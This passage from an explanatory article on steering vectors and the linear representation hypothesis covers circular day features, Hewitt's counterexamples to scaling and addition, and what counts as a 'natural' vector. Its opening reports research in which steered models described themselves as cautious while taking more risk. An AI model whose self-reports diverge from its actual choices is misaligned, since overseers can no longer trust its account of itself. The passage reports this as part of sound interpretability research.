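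The directions that changed a model's choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed how it described itself, so the researchers could combine them. When they combined them with opposite signs, models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse, in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

Finetuning may link a model's choices to its description of its own attitude to risk more closely than steering vectors do. The models that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained on risky choices could also describe their own attitude to risk. That training used gradient descent to change the model's choices, whereas most of the vectors in the risk-taking study were differences in means. The studies also used different models and questions, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain.

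The risk-taking study covers one trait and single decisions, so extending it to style is a guess. The gap may be smaller for style, because a model's style shows in the wording of its answers. Still, a researcher could build one warmth vector from descriptions of warm people and another from warm and cold letters. If the pattern holds, the first would mainly change how the model describes itself, while the second would change how it writes letters, perhaps with little effect on its summaries. A personality questionnaire would then be a poor test of either vector, and a researcher who wants warmer summaries would do better to build the vector from summaries and test it on them.

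## Do concepts correspond to directions?

Most steering methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.

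Steering can work even if the hypothesis is wrong. Someone who only wants negative text, and has a vector that reliably produces it, doesn't need to know why it works. The hypothesis matters when they want to predict what the vector will do at a new strength or combined with a second vector.

### Adding and scaling

The usual wording, that networks represent features as directions, mixes two ideas. One is that each concept lies along a single line. The other is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Chris Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, argues that the second idea matters more, and divides it into two claims:

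- Composition as addition: a model represents the presence of a concept by adding that concept's vector. It would represent informally written feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
- Intensity as scaling: more of a concept, or more confidence that it is present, corresponds to a longer vector in the same direction.

An activation is then a weighted sum, which is how Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis:

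h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one concept, and the matching x is the amount of that concept. If v in the steering equation h' = h + αv equals d₁, steering raises x₁ by α and doesn't change the other amounts. Doubling α should then produce more of the same effect, and adding a cheerfulness vector and a formality vector should produce text that is both cheerful and formal.

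*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines additive linearity using pairs of inputs that differ in one concept: adding the same vector to the representation of the first input in each pair must give exactly the representation of the second. The paper distinguishes this property from linear separability, which is all that an accurate linear probe establishes. A probe can separate two classes correctly even if no single vector turns members of one into members of the other.

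Sentiment only roughly fits the definition, because the shared direction that Du and colleagues found leaves out most of the difference between a typical good outcome and its bad counterpart.

The hypothesis grew out of work on word embeddings, where researchers noticed in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The accuracy of such arithmetic depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues note that, using a popular set of embeddings called GloVe, it solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

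### Some concepts or all of them

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that a network represents some of the features it uses as linear directions from the strong hypothesis that it represents all of them this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear too.

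One clear exception would refute the strong version. Lee and colleagues point out that no single failure could refute the weak version, and that success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that "Llama 3.1 8B represents formality linearly at layer 20, for these pairs of emails".

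Whether a linear probe finds a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The model represented the board linearly, but in different terms from those the researchers first chose. A formality probe could likewise fail because the model's categories of style differ from those of the person who labelled the examples.

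Smith doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts to look for. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and the same problem arises with "formal", which covers legal contracts, condolence letters and academic prose. Smith also argues that a network need not store knowledge as explicit features. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any component that represents the rule about knights. Similarly, a model could produce polite text through many small tendencies in word choice, without a politeness vector.

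### Days of the week form a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe the best-known exceptions to the idea that each concept corresponds to one direction. They grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, reconstructed activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months of the year.

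A circle and a pair of unrelated one-dimensional features both take up two dimensions. To distinguish them, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A map position might be reducible, because latitude and longitude could be independent. The two coordinates of a circle cannot be independent, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

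Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles to answer questions about which day falls a given number of days after another. Moving an activation around the circle changes the answer predictably.

A fixed steering vector can't do the same. Put Monday at (1, 0) and rotate by a seventh of a turn for each day:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
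| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies outside the circle in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, so the addition turns Thursday back towards Wednesday. The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them gives no steering vector. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation.

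This is a mild counterexample. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane in activation space. Olah adds that each point on such a circle still defines a direction, so one can steer toward Friday in the usual way. Most interpretability methods would need little change to handle features like these, but researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if addition or scaling failed.

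Sentiment runs between two opposites and has no obvious cycle, so a line is a more plausible shape for it than for the days of the week, which repeat. A set of emotions or registers might be arranged in a more complicated way.

### From a successful push to a representation

Researchers often treat a successful steering vector as a discovery about the model. For negative sentiment, the reasoning runs like this:

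1. Adding v makes the model's text more negative.
2. Later layers therefore respond to v as they respond to negativity in ordinary text.
3. Ordinary negative text therefore moves activations along v.
4. So v is the model's representation of negativity, and a longer v means more negativity.

The first step is an observation that holds only for the inputs and steering strengths tested. Many steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

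Changing a model's sentiment by adding a vector does not show that the model represents sentiment along that direction. A vector that raises the scores of gloomy words by a fixed amount also makes text more negative, without using whatever the model computes when it reads a bad review. The random directions that Hsu and colleagues tried were not competitive on sentiment, but they worked on other tasks, which shows that a direction can be useful for steering without having represented anything beforehand.

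A theoretical result could support the second and third steps. Park and others showed that, for concepts defined by pairs such as "king" and "queen", a shared direction, a working probe and a working steering vector can all be aspects of one structure, given a suitable way of measuring angles. But steering usually takes place in earlier layers, and as Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only the final layer, just before the model computes word scores.

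Testing the third step requires experiments on unsteered text. Tigges and colleagues ran some for sentiment. When they removed their sentiment direction from a model's activations, the model became much worse at classifying reviews it had previously got right.

Shukla ran a broader test in *Behavior Is Not Representation* and got a negative result. If a steering vector encodes a concept, Shukla reasoned, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should recover the feature labelled with that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, that feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This counts against the third step, but the autoencoder could also be at fault. Most of the concepts came from the automatic labels in AxBench, which are often poor, and Mayne and colleagues showed that an autoencoder's encoder misrepresents differences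 between activations.

The fourth step assumes there is only one such vector. Suppose later layers use only the sum of an activation's first two numbers. Adding (1, 0) then has exactly the same effect on the text as adding (0, 1), although the vectors are perpendicular. Similarly, the forum user jacob g w found several steering vectors in a real language model that were all perpendicular to each other and produced very similar behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because large families of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify which of them, if any, the model uses.

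### One vector for four tasks

The fourth step also assumes scaling and addition. In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments designed to break both.

In the first, Hewitt trained a single steering vector to produce four different behaviours at four different strengths. One of these is negative sentiment, tested with prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. A language model judges whether each response is negative. The vector produces negative text at one strength and a different behaviour at each of the other three. This conflicts with the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept, because changing the strength would then only make the text more or less negative.

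In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model well on a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third task unrelated to either. If adding vectors combined concepts, the sum should have made the model do the first two tasks together.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent on what the note calls a KL-regularised likelihood. An objective of this type has two parts. The likelihood part rewards a vector for making the desired answers more probable. The other part is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It normally keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original's, which discourages vectors that reach the goal by wrecking the text. For one vector v and four tasks, a joint loss could take this form:

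L(v) = Σ [−log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, αᵢv) + βDᵢ]

Here xᵢ is a prompt for task i, yᵢ is the desired answer, αᵢ is the task's strength, Dᵢ is the divergence and β scales the penalty. The four strengths multiply the same v, so training has to find one direction that produces the right behaviour at each strength.

Hewitt requires v at strength αᵢ to steer for task i alone, so of the 16 combinations of task and strength, only the four matching ones should show a clear effect. A vector that produced a mixture of all four behaviours at every strength would be much less surprising. The second experiment also requires selectivity, since the sum must steer for the third task and not for the first two.

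### How linear scores could do the same

It is tempting to conclude that the model must process these vectors in a very nonlinear way, and Hewitt does. But similar patterns can appear when a vector's effect on word scores is perfectly linear, because the model then has to choose between the words. Here are the scores of four invented words at four strengths:

| Strength α | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D |
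|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −40 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

Each score rises linearly with strength, by 10, 20, 30 or 40 per unit. Yet the most likely word changes from A at a strength of 1 to B, then C, then D as the strength increases, each with a probability of about 99%. "Ecstatic" replaced "happy" in the earlier example for the same reason.

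Addition can fail in the same way:

| Vector | Word for task 1 | Word for task 2 | Word for task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| v₂ | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The third word has a probability of about 2% with either vector alone and over 99.9% with their sum. It becomes the most likely word because it ranks second with each vector, while the vectors' effects on the two top-ranked words cancel when added.

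These examples involve single words, so they don't explain how Hewitt's vectors change whole responses. A vector added before the last layer also passes through attention and MLP blocks, which are nonlinear. Measuring how much of the effect comes from those blocks would require tracking the activations from layer to layer. In practice, the source matters less than the failed predictions, since a user who saw only the text at one strength, or with one vector, could not have predicted the text at other strengths or with other vectors.

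The experiments show that such vectors exist but do not show that they are common. Hewitt searched for them with a method that could adjust every number in the vector. Ordinary style vectors often combine better. Zhang and colleagues, for example, steered topic, formality and sentiment together. But their method calculated all three strengths jointly instead of adding fixed vectors, and Hewitt cites other studies in which researchers had trouble making several steering vectors work at once.

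Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, which is all the weak hypothesis requires, but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, especially in safety work. Hewitt recommends assuming that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and testing the results thoroughly.

### Are these vectors natural?

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that these vectors are artificial. Gradient descent will use any quirk of the model that lowers the loss, including responses to activations that no real text produces. Difference-in-means vectors and sparse autoencoder directions, by contrast, are derived from activations on real text. On this view, Hewitt found strange inputs to the later layers but learned little about how the model represents concepts.

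Hewitt sees no reason to regard the usual vectors as more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and the model may never produce an activation like it. Hewitt also points out that vectors trained by gradient descent perform better. He says that anyone who thinks the distinction is important should define "natural" and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples, and that this may well be possible.

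The point about averages is fair, but the point about performance is weaker. Gradient descent trains these vectors to steer well, so their success is not evidence that the model uses the same directions on its own.

For a definition of "natural" vectors to be usable, we would have to be able to classify a vector without first checking whether it scales and adds properly. Otherwise, "natural vectors behave linearly" would be true by definition. Vectors that meet the definition would also have to scale and combine more reliably, when tested, than vectors that don't.

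One candidate is to ask whether the steered activation still looks like an ordinary one. If μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance, then

distance² = (h' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)

measures how unusual the activation is, given how its numbers normally vary together. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, steering from the average with α = 2 gives a squared distance of about 11 along the difference in means and 20 along the classifier's direction. So this test does favour the difference in means. But halving α divides both figures by four, which means that the test applies to a vector at a particular strength and not to a direction as such. A difference in means can fail it at high strengths, and Hewitt's vector might pass it at some of its four strengths and fail at others. A vector could also pass and have nothing to do with the concept.

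Another option is to count a direction as natural only if the model writes along it during normal use. The output vectors of MLP neurons meet this condition, and Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Difference-in-means directions would not count unless someone showed that the model's own components write along them.

There may be no single correct definition of a feature. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* argues that a network may not implement one clean algorithm, which is a problem for the common idea that features are the basic units of the algorithm a network runs. Two researchers could then describe the same model with different sets of features, each natural by its own standard.

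### What successful steering says about style and sentiment

When adding a vector to a model's activations makes its restaurant reviews more negative, this shows that the later layers respond to the vector by producing more negative text, at least for the prompts and strength tested. The model might still represent negativity with a different vector, with several vectors, or nonlinearly.

Experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Du and colleagues separately provide evidence that a direction plays a part in how models process sentiment in text, but that one direction does not capture all of it. The weak hypothesis describes sentiment reasonably well if it means that one direction captures an important part of what the model represents.

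The evidence that style corresponds to directions is weaker, and it varies with the aspect of style. Tran and colleagues isolated tone and diction more cleanly than structure and perspective. Du and colleagues steered tone without changing the outcomes, which is consistent with concepts combining by addition, but they tested only single sentences at one high strength. Researchers could get better evidence by raising the strength of a formality vector in small steps and checking whether readers find each text more formal than the last. They could also add the formality vector to a separately built sentiment vector.
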